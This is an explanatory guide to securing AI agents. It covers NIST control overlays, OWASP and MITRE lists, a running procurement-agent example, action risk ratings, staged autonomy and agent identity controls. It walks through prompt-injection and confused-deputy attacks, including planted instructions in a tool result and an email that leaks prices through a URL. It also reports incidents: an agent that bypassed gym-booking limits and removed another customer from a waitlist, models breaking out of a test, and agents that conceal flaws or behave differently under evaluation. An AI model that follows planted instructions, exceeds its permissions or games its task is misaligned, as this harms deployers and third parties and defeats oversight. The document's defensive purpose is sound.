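A control overlay tailors SP 800-53 to one kind of system. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* defines overlays as "fully-specified sets" of controls, enhancements and supplementary guidance. NIST or an industry group selects and adjusts the controls once, and each organisation can start from the result.

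Overlays are older than AI agents. NIST has one for industrial control systems, and *Navigating the NIST industrial control systems overlay* (2023) advises that people who manage IT in laboratories or factories probably need to apply overlays. Locking a screen after a few idle minutes is good practice in an office, but the overlay warns against it in a control room, where an operator who has to type a password during an emergency may lose important time. NIST also keeps a public repository of overlays, including one for sensitive but unclassified government information.

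#### The plan for AI systems

NIST proposed control overlays for securing AI systems in a concept paper in August 2025. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported NIST's reasoning that AI systems are mostly software but bring security challenges that other software does not. The paper set out five use cases: generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, multiple agents, and controls for developers. It gave an assistant that works across an enterprise as an example of an agent, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Issues Special Publication for Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems*.

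NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* describes both single-agent and multi-agent systems as making decisions and acting with limited human supervision to achieve complex goals. The multi-agent description adds that several agents "coordinate actions". Each agent's output becomes another agent's input, so to secure the system, a deployer has to control the messages between agents as well as each agent's access.

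The procurement agent shows how an organisation could pick the wrong case. It is a single agent on the day of deployment, but months later other agents rely on its approvals, and the organisation is running a multi-agent system without having decided to build one. If the organisation chose its controls only at the start, it would have none for the connections that formed later.

In January 2026 NIST (2026) issued an annotated outline, a plan with some worked examples. It divides the overlays into an overview and four volumes, with both agent cases in the last volume, NISTIR 8605D. NIST had first hoped to publish a draft early in the fiscal year that began in October 2025, but in the outline it moved the overview and the first volume, on predictive AI, to April to June 2026. It expected to finish all the volumes in 2027, "pending available resources".

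The project has apparently fallen behind that schedule too. NIST's project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, was updated on 20 October 2026 to announce the new name. The only overlay text it offers is the January outline on predictive AI, and there is no draft for agents.

#### Three controls before and after adaptation

The outline is still useful to organisations that deploy agents because it shows how NIST adapts a control. Predictive AI learns from past data to make forecasts. NIST's two examples are a system that predicts machine failures and one that screens job applicants.

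NIST starts from its own taxonomy of attacks on AI and matches each attack to controls in SP 800-53. It then marks the controls that an organisation should already have, assuming it has implemented the moderate set. Finally, it adjusts the controls for the use case by changing the requirement, filling in a blank or rewriting the explanatory discussion. The table paraphrases three of the adjusted controls.

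| Control | In the general catalogue | In the outline for predictive AI |
|---|---|---|
| AC-6, least privilege | Give users, and processes acting for them, only the access that their tasks need. | The rule is the same. NIST adds that it covers non-human identities, including AI agents, and suggests a separate identity for each training pipeline, service and monitoring agent. |
| RA-5, vulnerability scanning | Scan for weaknesses at a frequency that the organisation chooses. | NIST fills in the blank: at deployment, after significant changes to the model or its pipeline, and at intervals based on risk. |
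| SC-7(10), preventing exfiltration | Stop data from leaving the system without permission, and test for leaks at a chosen frequency. | The rule is the same. NIST extends it to information about the model and its training data, and suggests testing whether an attacker can insert data that makes the model reveal more. |

The outline treats 11 controls this way. NIST rewrites the discussion of all 11 and fills in a blank for one, RA-5, but doesn't change any of the requirements. Six of the 11 are outside the moderate set, so an organisation that implemented only that set would not have them. On this evidence, an overlay is mainly a shortlist with explanations. That has some value, since many security teams think of least privilege as a rule about staff accounts, but it may disappoint readers who expect an overlay to add new safeguards.

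A deployer could extend the same three controls to the procurement agent without waiting for NIST. For RA-5, it might scan again whenever the vendor changes the underlying model or anyone connects a new tool. For AC-6, it might give the agent one identity for reading contracts and another for approving payments. SC-7(10) is harder to apply because the agent's job includes emailing suppliers, so leaked data can leave by the same route as legitimate messages. The deployer would have to test whether a planted instruction can make the agent attach a contract to an ordinary reply.

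The overlays assume that an organisation already has the moderate set of controls, which limits who can use them as written. A large bank or a federal contractor may well have those controls, but a firm with 40 employees and one IT manager probably doesn't, and a list of additions to the moderate set would leave out most of what it needs. NIST asked reviewers for alternatives to this assumption. It also says that the overlays are voluntary and that organisations can use as many or as few of the suggestions as they like.

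NIST is also revising its taxonomy of attacks. In November it released a draft edition that focuses on agents and indexes attacks on them separately, with comments open until 18 December (NIST, 2026). *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), the draft's publication page, describes its purpose as a common language for later standards and practice guides. If NIST keeps to its method, the agent overlay will depend on this list of attacks, which may be a good reason to have left the overlay until last.

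### Lists of attacks and safeguards from outside government

A framework of controls contains little information about what attackers do. The agencies recommend two non-government sources for that, OWASP and MITRE ATLAS.

OWASP is a nonprofit foundation best known for its list of the ten most serious flaws in web applications. Its *Top 10 for Agentic Applications for 2026*, published in December 2025, does the same for agents. The entries include goal hijack (an attacker redirects the agent), tool misuse, identity and privilege abuse, poisoned memory, insecure communication between agents, and cascading failures. Each has examples and suggested mitigations. A team can go through the list in an afternoon and ask how each entry might happen to its own agent. This is probably the quickest useful exercise in any of these documents.

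ATLAS, from MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the federal government, is a matrix of the goals that attackers of AI systems pursue, such as stealing data, and the techniques they use to reach each goal. It also includes case studies of real attacks and research demonstrations. Security teams use it to plan tests and decide what to monitor. It takes more expertise to use than the OWASP list, and the extra effort is worthwhile mostly for organisations that have staff to hunt for intruders.

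The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors warn that such lists have gaps. They write that existing frameworks concentrate on the weaknesses of language models and that industry reports emphasise the misuse of AI platforms, so some attacks unique to agents "may not be fully captured or addressed". The warning was already a little out of date in May. It cites OWASP's 2025 list for language models, although their own further reading includes the newer list for agents. MITRE had also begun adding techniques against agents to ATLAS in late 2025.

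The warning is still right in substance. A list can only include attacks that somebody has carried out or thought of, and the same agencies acknowledge that intelligence about threats to agents is still developing. A deployer that finds its situation in neither list should not conclude that it is safe.

Smaller organisations may get more from the CIS Controls, which the nonprofit Center for Internet Security maintains. The 18 controls are divided into 153 safeguards, and the Center marks 56 of these as the minimum for any organisation. In late 2025 it announced that it would write two companion guides with the security companies Astrix and Cequence. One would apply the controls to AI agents and the other to the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting models to tools. The controls already require inventories of software and accounts, and a company has to know which agents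 it runs before it can apply more specialised advice.

### Matching the procurement agent's risks to the frameworks

The Careful Adoption guidance describes an attack on a procurement agent. The attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, inherits the agent's permissions, and then alters contracts and approves payments without triggering an alert. The organisation is slow to notice because every action runs under the agent's trusted identity, which makes the logs look legitimate.

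The agencies call this a "confused deputy" attack, in which someone gets a trusted program with wide permissions to do what they could not do themselves. The table separates three risks in the agencies' story and adds a fourth that can arise without an attacker.

| Risk | Closest element in the frameworks | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| The agent has broad access that nobody reviews after deployment. | CSF outcome PR.AA-05; SP 800-53 control AC-6 | Very little, provided the deployer treats the agent as an account holder. |
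| An attacker takes over the minor tool. | CSF supply chain outcomes (GV.SC); SP 800-53 supply chain family (SR) | A trustworthy supplier's tool can still pass on text that the model follows as an instruction. |
| Someone without authority acts through the agent. | SP 800-207's check on each request; OWASP's entry on identity and privilege abuse | The check may cover only the agent and miss the person behind the request. |
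| The agent does something that its permissions allow but its task does not. | No specific control in the government frameworks | The deployer has to define the task and find its own way to enforce it. |

The first risk is the easiest to deal with and causes most of the damage in the agencies' example. The attacker would have inherited far less access if the organisation had reviewed the agent's permissions after deployment and removed those the agent didn't need, which required no new framework.

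The supply chain controls treat the second risk like the risk from any purchased software, which an organisation manages by knowing the supplier, checking that the component is genuine and keeping it up to date. These steps would lower the chance of a compromise. But a document search tool from a reputable supplier can work exactly as intended and still return a contract containing a planted instruction.

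Zero trust checks every request, but this helps with the third risk only if the request identifies whoever started it. NIST has a separate project on this problem. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), written in October, is the second post in NIST's series on agents' identity and authorisation.

As an example of the fourth risk, suppose a manager tells the procurement agent to clear the backlog of unpaid invoices before the end of the quarter. The agent approves all of them, including several that the company is disputing. It has permission to approve invoices, no outsider has interfered, and the backlog is gone. The closest guidance in the Key Practices is practice 1.3, which is to give agents instructions that clearly identify the task's scope and limits. It is the only one of the ten technical practices under the first heading for which NIST, NSA and CISA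 cite no existing standard.

Some older controls partly address the problem of keeping an agent to its task. SP 800-53 has a control on rules of behaviour (PL-4), but it is for people, who must confirm that they have read the rules and will follow them. An agent can produce the same confirmation, but that would give no assurance that it will follow the rules. Requiring a second person to release each payment, under separation of duties (AC-5), would limit the damage but would not define the agent's task. The AI RMF would have led the deployer to record the agent's purpose, and OWASP's entry on tool misuse covers agents that misapply a legitimate tool. An auditor could not use any of these to test whether the agent keeps to its task.

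### Too many documents, and whether overlays help

A deployer that followed every reference so far would have a dozen documents to read. Several are drafts, and between them they use two names for the same technology. The CSF, SP 800-53, SP 800-207, the CIS Controls, the Careful Adoption guidance and the Key Practices all include least privilege, in slightly different words. Working out which version applies takes time that a security team could spend on the agent.

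*Operationalizing AI Guidance* (Crichton, Reddy and Ji, 2026), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, also finds that researchers have done a great deal of useful work on adopting AI in general, but that it can easily get lost "in the sea of collective AI efforts".

One response came in October, when NIST (2026) published a draft revision of its security handbook for executives, which includes an overview of NIST's main frameworks and how they relate to one another. Executives may find this useful, but an engineer won't learn from it what to change on the procurement agent's account.

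Overlays are a better answer, at least in principle. An organisation that already uses SP 800-53 has staff who know the controls, software that tracks them and auditors who test them. An overlay adds the advice on agents to those controls, so least privilege for agents becomes a note under AC-6 instead of another document to reconcile. NIST also plans to release the finished overlays in data formats that organisations can load into their own tools. The overlay approach is close to what Amazon, Microsoft and several trade groups asked for when they told NIST to extend its frameworks instead of starting a new one. The federal AI Action Plan takes the same approach to incidents, calling for AI incident response to be built into existing doctrine and best practices (cited in Raunak and Cihon, 2026, *AI Incident Management*, slides for NIST's May workshop).

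The argument is weaker for organisations that don't use SP 800-53, including most small companies. For them an overlay is another federal document to read, and it makes sense only alongside a catalogue of a thousand safeguards. They would do better with the CIS minimum, the OWASP list and the Careful Adoption guidance. Even large organisations have nothing to adopt yet, and five more reports will increase the amount of guidance before they reduce it.

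An overlay also won't close the gap in the crosswalk if NIST only rewrites discussions, as it has so far, because more commentary on AC-6 won't create a control on whether an agent keeps to its task. The January outline invites reviewers to propose controls that SP 800-53 does not contain, so NIST could still add one. Until it does, a deployer can draft a small overlay of its own by adding a line to each of its existing controls on what it means for the agent, and writing a new entry for the scope of the task, with a named person who checks it.

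## Choosing which tasks to give an agent, and in what order

The Careful Adoption guidance, by the Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors, includes ways to check that an agent keeps to its task, such as comparing its stated intentions with its behaviour. But the guidance also says that many methods for evaluating agents' security are still evolving, so the deployer's choice of task matters a lot. Its strictest advice is to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad access. It also asks organisations to consider other ways of dealing with repetitive work, including "reducing or eliminating low-value processes", because these may carry less risk than an agent.

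The agencies don't define "low-risk". They describe agents as suited to repetitive, well-defined tasks, but ordinary programs also work best on such tasks. Suppose the procurement agent's organisation receives 1,000 invoices a month (all the figures for this organisation are invented), and 800 match a purchase order exactly. A short script can compare the supplier, amount and order number and pass those 800. Planted instructions can't mislead the script, because it doesn't interpret text. The organisation could also stop requiring approval for purchases under $50, which might take care of another 50 invoices.

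Somebody has to read the remaining 150 invoices, perhaps because the supplier split an order or described the goods differently. An agent could help with those, but they are the least repetitive invoices. A deployer that follows the advice on simpler solutions will therefore consider agents mostly for work that needs some judgement, which is harder to call low-risk.

### Five classes of risk

The agencies sort the risks of agents into five classes:

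- **Privilege.** The agent has more access than its task needs, or somebody steals its credentials. For example, a calendar assistant can read everyone's meetings instead of only those of the person using it.
- **Design and configuration.** The organisation sets the system up insecurely. For example, it checks a customer support agent's permissions only at start-up, so an attacker who later takes over the agent's scheduling component can still use them to reach customers' accounts.
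- **Behaviour.** The agent acts in a way its designers did not intend, or misleads them. It might find a security flaw and conceal it instead of reporting it.
- **Structural.** Trouble spreads through the connections between agents, tools and outside services. One agent makes up an answer when a search fails, and the next agent accepts it as true.
- **Accountability.** Nobody can work out what caused an action. Several agents each handle part of a payment approval, the payment turns out to be wrong, and the logs are too fragmented to show where the error arose.

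The risk classes overlap. The agencies use the procurement agent to illustrate privilege risks, but the example also includes a structural problem, because other agents trust its outputs, and an accountability problem, because its logs look legitimate. The classes are probably most useful as questions to ask about a proposed task.

A deployer can do much to reduce the risks from excess privilege and poor configuration whatever the task is, but behavioural, structural and accountability risks depend more on the task. A vague goal leaves more room for unintended behaviour, and even a trivial task carries structural risk if several other systems rely on the result. An organisation that has to explain its decisions to a regulator or a rejected supplier should hesitate before handing those decisions to a group of agents.

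### Rating the agent's possible actions

The agencies recommend that operators classify an agent's actions "by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility" and apply suitable safeguards. They give no scale, thresholds or worked example, so each deployer has to turn this into a procedure.

A sensible first step is to list every action the agent's tools and credentials allow, including those nobody plans to request. A mail tool that can send messages, for example, may also be able to forward and delete them. The deployer then rates each action for impact, likelihood and reversibility. Impact is the harm to the organisation and to outsiders if the action goes wrong. Likelihood is the chance of that happening, whether through error or attack. Reversibility depends on whether the deployer can undo the action, how quickly, and whether doing so requires anyone else's cooperation.

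Likelihood is the hardest of these to estimate for agents, because there is little evidence to base the estimate on. The agencies write that tests of agents' security can be sensitive to minor changes in wording and may only partly capture real conditions, and an attacker will look for the wording that works. In ordinary risk management, an organisation might multiply impact by likelihood and tolerate a severe harm that is rare enough, but with agents it is prudent to base most decisions on impact and reversibility.

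The ratings below, for the procurement agent, are invented, and another organisation could reasonably choose different ones.

| Action | Impact | Likelihood of error or misuse | Can the deployer undo it? | Decision at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search the contract repository | Low | Low | Nothing to undo | Allow |
| Open a web page that a supplier links to | Low | Medium | Nothing to undo | Allow |
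| Compare an invoice with its contract and purchase record | Low | Medium | Yes | Allow |
| Draft a reply to a supplier | Low | Medium | Yes, until someone sends it | Allow |
| Send the reply | Medium | Medium | No | Only after a person approves |
| Approve an invoice | High | Low | Only if the supplier or bank returns the money | Only after a person approves |
| Change a supplier's bank details | High | Medium | Yes, but not payments already made | Withhold |

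The rating depends on how finely the deployer divides the actions. "Approve an invoice" gets a high rating because it includes the largest invoice the company ever receives. Approving invoices of up to $200 from existing suppliers might rate low. But an agent could approve 500 of these in one night, for a total of up to $100,000, so the deployer would also need to cap the daily total.

### How two low-rated actions can combine

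An agent that can read but not change anything can still leak data. Heaton (2026), in *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own*, a consultant's commentary on British guidance, explains that this can happen if the agent can see private information, read material from outside and make outbound connections.

The procurement agent can do all of this by reading its email and using the first two actions in the table. A supplier's email contains a hidden instruction to look up what the company pays a competitor, then open a web page whose address ends in that price. The agent searches the contracts and opens the page, as it is allowed to do. The attacker's web server records the address of every page requested, so the attacker now has the price. Each action had a low impact rating and nothing to undo, but together they gave away confidential information that the company can't get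 back. The agencies warn more generally that agents may chain actions in unanticipated sequences, turning minor errors into major problems.

Checking every combination by hand soon becomes impractical. Seven actions form 21 pairs and 20 actions form 190, not counting sequences of three. For leaks, the deployer can use Heaton's three conditions as a shortcut, marking each action that reads private data, takes in outside text or sends anything out, and then making sure that the permitted actions don't cover all three. The procurement agent has to read contracts and suppliers' emails to do its job, so the deployer would have to restrict what it sends by changing the decision on web pages from "allow" to "withhold" and continuing to require human approval for outgoing mail.

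This shortcut won't catch combinations that leak nothing, such as creating a supplier record and then approving that supplier's invoice. For problems that arise between components, the agencies suggest System Theoretic Process Analysis, a method from safety engineering. Analysts begin with a loss the organisation can't accept, such as paying a fraudster. They map who or what controls each part of the system, identify which commands would be dangerous in which circumstances, and look for how those commands might come about. A full analysis requires trained people, but even an hour spent working backwards from a payment to a fraudster will probably reveal sequences that nobody would notice in a list of single actions.

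### Widening the permitted set in stages

The agencies advise operators to increase an agent's access and autonomy in phases, and to use continuous evaluation to decide when to expand and when to roll back. They leave the criteria to the deployer. It should write them down before the agent starts, because after a good first month people will want to expand its role anyway. A plan for the procurement agent might look like this:

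1. The agent compares invoices and drafts replies, and staff take every action. It moves on after 500 invoices without a serious error in its recommendations, and after testers have tried it on invoices with planted instructions.
2. The agent approves matching invoices of up to $200 itself, to a daily total of $2,000, during office hours. It moves on after three months without a wrong payment.
3. The agent does the same at night and at weekends. Larger invoices still wait for a person.

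If an agent processes 500 invoices without a serious error, and each counts as an independent trial, one can be 95% confident only that its true rate of serious errors is below about 0.6% (roughly three divided by the number of trials). At 150 invoices a month, that still allows almost one serious error a month. The calculation also assumes that later invoices resemble the ones in the trial. An attacker's invoice won't, which is why the plan includes planted instructions. The agencies add that agents may change their behaviour during an evaluation, which makes a clean trial record weaker evidence still.

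The plan also needs conditions for returning the agent to an earlier stage. One wrong payment might send it back to stage 1, and so might a new model from the vendor, since the agent's record comes from different software. The agencies recommend keeping earlier versions of the agent so that the operator can restore one known to behave well, though this doesn't recover money already paid out. A rollback also works only if somebody can still do the job by hand, so an organisation that dismisses its invoice clerks at stage 3 has largely given up that option.

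The agencies want mechanisms to stop an agent approved for low-risk tasks from moving to higher-risk ones on its own. People can also move an agent into riskier work without deciding to, by connecting another tool or using the agent's output for a purpose whose risk nobody has rated. The deployer should redo the risk ratings whenever this happens.

### Whether "low-risk only" is a limit or a starting point

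The agencies state the low-risk rule in their introduction, but in their conclusion they advise deploying agents incrementally, "beginning with clearly defined low risk tasks", which implies that other tasks will follow. They also say at the start that agents "increasingly operate across critical infrastructure and defence sectors" and support mission-critical capabilities. Some of these agents may do low-risk work, such as summarising maintenance reports at a power station, but it is unlikely that every agent supporting a mission-critical capability does.

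In their detailed recommendations, the agencies also assume that agents will do some consequential work. For "high stakes actions", they want both human approval and agreement among several agents. An organisation that gave agents only low-risk tasks would have little use for these safeguards.

Later statements from Australia suggest that the rule is a starting point, at least for organisations. In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI researchers. In response, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated its warnings but still encouraged organisations to adopt AI, "beginning with clearly defined, lower-risk use cases" before expanding agents' autonomy and privileges. It also described agents as a potential "powerful force multiplier" for cyber defenders.

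The low-risk rule is hard to apply to cyber defence, because a defending agent may have to disconnect servers or lock accounts. The argument for using agents there is mainly speed. A speaker in GovCIO Media's *What New Guidance Says For Securing Agentic AI Systems* expects that if attackers use agents, defenders will have to respond at the same speed with the same tools. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre is a little more reserved in *One does not simply defend agentically*, where it accepts that defenders can't use AI in the same way as attackers but still sees a lot of potential.

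The rule probably works best as a default, where anyone who wants to give an agent riskier work has to justify it. The rule would be more useful if the agencies had described what a good justification includes.

### The gym booking

Even a plainly low-risk task can end badly for someone else. In August 2026, Australia's ABC News reported on a man called Andrew who had asked an AI agent to book his morning gym classes. He used OpenClaw, which connects a language model to websites, calendars and other services. According to Information Age's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout*, the agent got around the gym's restrictions and reserved classes months in advance.

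Andrew then asked whether the agent could also move him up a waiting list. The booking software did not properly check who was making a request, so the agent removed the customer in first place and told Andrew he had gone from fourth to third. When he asked it to put the other customer back, it replied that it couldn't.

Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) called this Australia's first known autonomous AI hack. The evidence is thin. Andrew works for a company that sells AI products, which made many readers sceptical. OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, also told Information Age that the latest models from the top laboratories usually refuse to do such things. But the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) took the report seriously enough to issue a statement the next day. It treated the case as specification gaming, in which an agent achieves its objective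 in a way that conflicts with what the user intended.

If the story is true, it shows why a deployer should rate individual actions as well as tasks. Most people would consider booking a gym class harmless and easy to cancel. But even a careful list of actions might not have helped, because Andrew had no reason to know that the gym's software would let one customer remove another. Niusha Shafiabady, an IT professor at Australian Catholic University, told Information Age that AI didn't create this flaw but only found it faster than a human would. That is fair, but the deployer still has a problem, because it can inspect its own systems but has to guess what other people's will permit.

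The Australian agency therefore recommends that a person review and approve an agent's actions, particularly where the agent may deal with third-party services or other users. The procurement agent would be dealing with a third-party service whenever it logged in to a supplier's ordering website. The deployer could reasonably rate every action there as irreversible until learning otherwise.

### How security chiefs weigh restriction against usefulness

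Security chiefs are already planning for agents that do more than the low-risk rule allows. *CISOs Build Practical Playbook for Governing Agentic AI* (Damore, 2026) reports that more than 30 chief information security officers met weekly to work out how companies can adopt agents safely, and produced a toolkit. The systems they considered make decisions and interact with "sensitive enterprise data and infrastructure", which a rule limiting agents to non-sensitive tasks would exclude. *CISOs Race to Control AI Agents Without Destroying Their Value* (Townsend, 2026) describes security leaders struggling to stop agents with excessive privileges from causing unintended harm.

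Restricting an agent may sacrifice less of its benefit than critics fear. Suppose a clerk spends six minutes on each of the procurement department's 150 difficult invoices, or 15 hours a month. If the agent prepares a recommendation that the clerk can check in two minutes, the work falls to five hours. This saves two-thirds of the clerk's time, even though the agent cannot make payments. Removing the check would save the other five hours but put every payment at risk. Restrictions sacrifice more when work depends on speed, such as containing an intruder at three in the morning, because waiting for a person loses most of the benefit.

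In Alspach (2026), *Why Rogue AI Agents Are A Wake-Up Call For Security Teams*, executives at security vendors and technology resellers acknowledged that the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic may not be broadly relevant to businesses that don't test advanced cyber models. But they also said that businesses can no longer assume an AI provider's built-in safeguards will meet their needs. These executives have an interest in selling additional protection, though the government agencies give the same warning.

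The research firm Gartner predicted that up to 40% of enterprise applications would include task-specific agents by the end of 2026, up from less than 5% in 2025, according to TechInformed. The forecast counts applications, so it doesn't show how many organisations use the agents or what for. An application whose agent sorts support tickets counts the same as one whose agent issues refunds. If the forecast is even roughly right, many organisations will get agents through updates to software they already own, without having chosen a task for them, and will first have to find out what those agents can do.

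### The UK's advice of August 2026

The NCSC, one of the six agencies behind the Careful Adoption guidance, published its own interim advice on 20 August, which formal guidance will eventually replace. The advice is mainly for organisations that build environments in which agents have significant autonomy. According to Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, the NCSC wants these organisations to determine how much autonomy an agent needs and how much risk they will accept before choosing controls. People may approve the agent's actions in advance, watch it and intervene when necessary, or let it run without review.

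If a failure would exceed the organisation's risk tolerance, the NCSC recommends additional safeguards, but a strict reading of the Careful Adoption guidance would rule out using an agent for that task. *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026) adds that organisations should regularly reassess whether an agent's autonomy is still proportionate.

The NCSC is also more specific about how to limit a task, advising organisations to document what is inside and outside the agent's scope, including "red lines" it must not cross, and to tell the agent when to stop and ask for approval. On long tasks, they may have to repeat critical instructions, because an agent's software can compress earlier text and lose a constraint. The procurement agent's planned move from office hours to nights and weekends also follows an NCSC suggestion.

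The NCSC still prefers simple tasks for agents. In May it expected agents to bring significant benefits, particularly where work is repetitive, well understood and low-risk, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. It also said that an organisation should not deploy an agent whose actions it cannot understand, monitor or contain, as Greenberg reports in *NCSC Releases New Guidance on Secure Agentic AI Deployment*.

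The August advice is easier for an organisation whose agents already do consequential work to apply than a rule it has already broken. Its weakness is that it relies on risk tolerance, which each organisation sets for itself, and an organisation may readily tolerate harm to other people. For example, Andrew risked very little by asking about the waiting list, but a customer lost a place on it and had no say.

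## Giving the agent an identity and limited permissions

The agent needs a way to log in to the systems its task involves. For the procurement agent, these are the mailbox, the contract repository and the finance system. Each system has to establish who or what is making a request (authentication), then decide whether that party may do what it has requested (authorisation). The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors call identity "every bit as important as privilege". Strict limits on what the procurement agent may do are of little use if the agent can log in as somebody else, or if somebody else can log in as the agent.

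### Why an agent should not borrow a login or share a key

The quickest way to connect an agent is to give it an existing login. Suppose the organisation sets up the procurement agent with its finance manager's username and password. The agent can then do everything the manager can, including looking up salaries and changing suppliers' bank details. The finance system records the agent's approvals under the manager's name, so if a payment is fraudulent, investigators can't tell which of the two approved it. To shut the agent out quickly, the organisation has to lock out the manager too.

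NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from August 2026, calls credential sharing "a bad idea in all contexts", but reports that people now commonly connect agents this way. Sharing credentials weakens non-repudiation, the ability to prove who carried out a transaction so that they can't plausibly deny it later. Such proof matters most for payments and health records.

Employees can create the same problem without giving anyone a password. Many run agents on their own computers, under their own user accounts, to write code or build spreadsheets. Such an agent can impersonate the employee and use all their access, and the organisation may have no central record of the agent. NIST expects people to keep doing this because it is convenient, and suggests confining local agents to a tightly controlled container.

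An API key is a long string of characters that a program sends with each request to an online service. It proves only that the sender has the key, so if five agents share one, nobody can tell from the service's logs which of them acted. Cancelling the key also stops all five. NIST notes that organisations often leave keys unprotected in configuration files and logs, where an attacker can find them. An agent can find them too, and may use one to get around a restriction.

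NIST acknowledges that these problems are old. Agents make them worse mainly because they are fast and persistent. An employee with too much access may never use most of it, but an agent may try one route after another until one works.

### What the agencies recommend

The Careful Adoption guidance gives advice on identity in several chapters, some mainly for developers and some for deployers. An organisation that buys an agent will therefore have to ask the vendor about the advice for developers, starting with whether each agent has its own identity.

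The agencies want developers to build each agent as a "distinct principal", meaning a separate holder of permissions, with its own cryptographic keys or certificates. Typically, the agent has a secret private key and a matching public key that other systems know. To authenticate the agent, the finance system sends it a random number. The agent's software signs the number with the private key, and the finance system checks the signature with the public key. The private key never crosses the network. It should also stay out of the text that the model processes, since a planted instruction could make the model reveal any secret in that text.

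The deployer then keeps a registry of the agents it knows and the role each may perform. Systems refuse any agent or key missing from the registry. The agencies also advise periodically comparing the registry with the agents that are running. This can reveal unlisted agents, which may be intruders or colleagues' experiments, and listed agents that no longer run, whose accounts someone could take over.

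Agents and services should authenticate each other. When a customer's browser connects to a bank, the transport layer security (TLS) protocol verifies the bank's identity but usually not the customer's. With mutual TLS, both sides present certificates, so the finance system can reject an impostor agent, and the agent can avoid sending invoices to a fake finance system. The agencies recommend mutual TLS "to ensure non-repudiation", but this overstates what it does, because it leaves no signed record of each message to settle a later dispute. Signing commands cryptographically, which the agencies recommend separately, comes closer to non-repudiation.

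Credentials should expire when the job is complete. For high-impact actions, the agencies want organisations to use "just-in-time" credentials, which are issued only when the agent needs them. A token that lasts four months, like those the OpenID Foundation's members have seen, gives a thief far longer to use it than a short-lived one, which might last ten minutes. But even in ten minutes, an attacker's program that makes a request every three seconds can make 200 requests. NIST therefore also recommends tokens that work only with a particular service, and a protocol called Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, which requires whoever presents a token to prove that they hold the matching private key, so a stolen token is useless on its own. In September, NIST (2026) finalised its guidelines on protecting tokens.

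An agent with a valid credential may still lack permission for a particular action. The agencies want a central policy service to verify identity and authorisation at each request. This prevents the agent from acting on outdated permissions, which can happen when a system checks only at start-up. A central service can also enforce limits that no single system could, such as a daily total across two payment systems. But every action then depends on the service. If it fails, the agent should stop rather than continue unchecked, so the deployer should expect some interruptions.

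No agent should be able to raise its own privileges. The deployer must also prevent it from editing the registry or starting a sub-agent with wider access than its own, since either would let it raise its privileges indirectly. Agents will sometimes have good reason to request more access. SpruceID, a digital identity company, told NIST that these requests should go to a human approver or another authorised agent, and should make sense to someone who hasn't followed the task. A human approver seems safer where the agents already trust one another.

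Finally, an agent that hands work to another agent also hands over some authority. The agencies prohibit unapproved delegation and want each grant of authority to have an expiry time and be recorded in a chain. No grant should give more authority than the one before it. For example, the procurement agent's chain might show that the purchasing manager authorised the agent to approve invoices until 31 October, and that the agent then let a document-reading agent open one contract for five minutes.

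### The procurement attack without these controls

In the agencies' scenario, the attacker begins by compromising a low-risk tool. They leave the type of tool open, so suppose it is a currency converter from a small software company, which the agent uses when a supplier invoices in euros. The agent has a single long-lived token for email, contracts and the finance system. The attack could go like this:

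1. The attacker breaks into the software company and alters the converter.
2. The next time the agent uses it, the converter returns an exchange rate followed by a sentence stating that a paper supplier has changed banks and that its contract and purchase record need updating.
3. The model requests the changes. The agent's software attaches the token, and both systems accept it, because the agent has had write access since its first day.
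4. The attacker emails a $48,000 invoice in the paper supplier's name. It agrees with the altered records, so the agent approves it.
5. A second agent, which makes payments, trusts the procurement agent's approvals and sends the money.

The attacker had no right to change contracts or approve payments, which makes the procurement agent a confused deputy. If the converter runs in the same environment as the agent, the attacker may also be able to copy the token and send requests directly, which the finance system could not distinguish from the agent's.

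The logs accurately record that the procurement agent updated a contract, compared an invoice with it and approved the invoice. Investigators would find no failed logins or unfamiliar accounts, and the agencies warn that detection tools tuned to normal behaviour may miss this kind of deception. The organisation might learn of the theft only when the real supplier complains that it has not been paid.

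### The same attack with the controls in place

Suppose the deployer has followed the advice. The converter runs separately from the agent, under its own identity, and may only return exchange rates. The agent may read contracts and purchase records but not change them. It may approve matching invoices of up to $200 each, with a daily limit of $2,000. The policy service checks every request.

| What the attacker tries | Result | Reason |
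|---|---|---|
| Log in to the finance system as the converter | Refused | The converter's identity has no permissions there. |
| Use a token copied from the agent | Refused | The token has expired, or the attacker lacks the matching private key. |
| Connect an unauthorised agent | Refused | The registry does not list its key. |
| Plant an instruction to change a supplier's bank details | Refused | The agent has read-only access to contracts and purchase records. |
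| Plant an instruction to give the agent write access | Refused | Agents cannot change their own permissions. |
| Get the agent to approve the $48,000 invoice | Held for a person | The amount exceeds the agent's limit. |
| Get the agent to tell the payment agent to pay anyway | Refused | No recorded grant covers the payment. |
| Return a false exchange rate | Accepted | The converter may supply rates, and none of these controls tests whether a rate is right. |

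The false exchange rate works because the converter misuses a permission it needs. Suppose a supplier working with the attacker bills €170 for an order worth $153. At the true rate of $1.10 to the euro, the invoice comes to $187 and doesn't match the order. If the converter returns a rate of $0.90, the invoice appears to come to $153, so the agent approves it and the organisation loses $34. The spending limits keep such losses small, but the identity controls would not detect them, because the right agent is using a valid credential for a permitted action. The deployer could catch the false rate by comparing it with a second source, in line with the agencies' advice to check critical outputs against several sources.

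The attacker can still make the agent read contracts, since that is part of its job. A commenter on NIST's post objected that permissions control what an agent can reach "but not what the agent does with the permission".

These controls also assume that the attacker hasn't taken over the computer that runs the agent. An intruder on that computer could use the private key without copying it. The agencies recommend attestation, in which an agent proves cryptographically that it is running the expected, unmodified code. This would detect some tampering with the software, but not a planted instruction, because that doesn't change the code.

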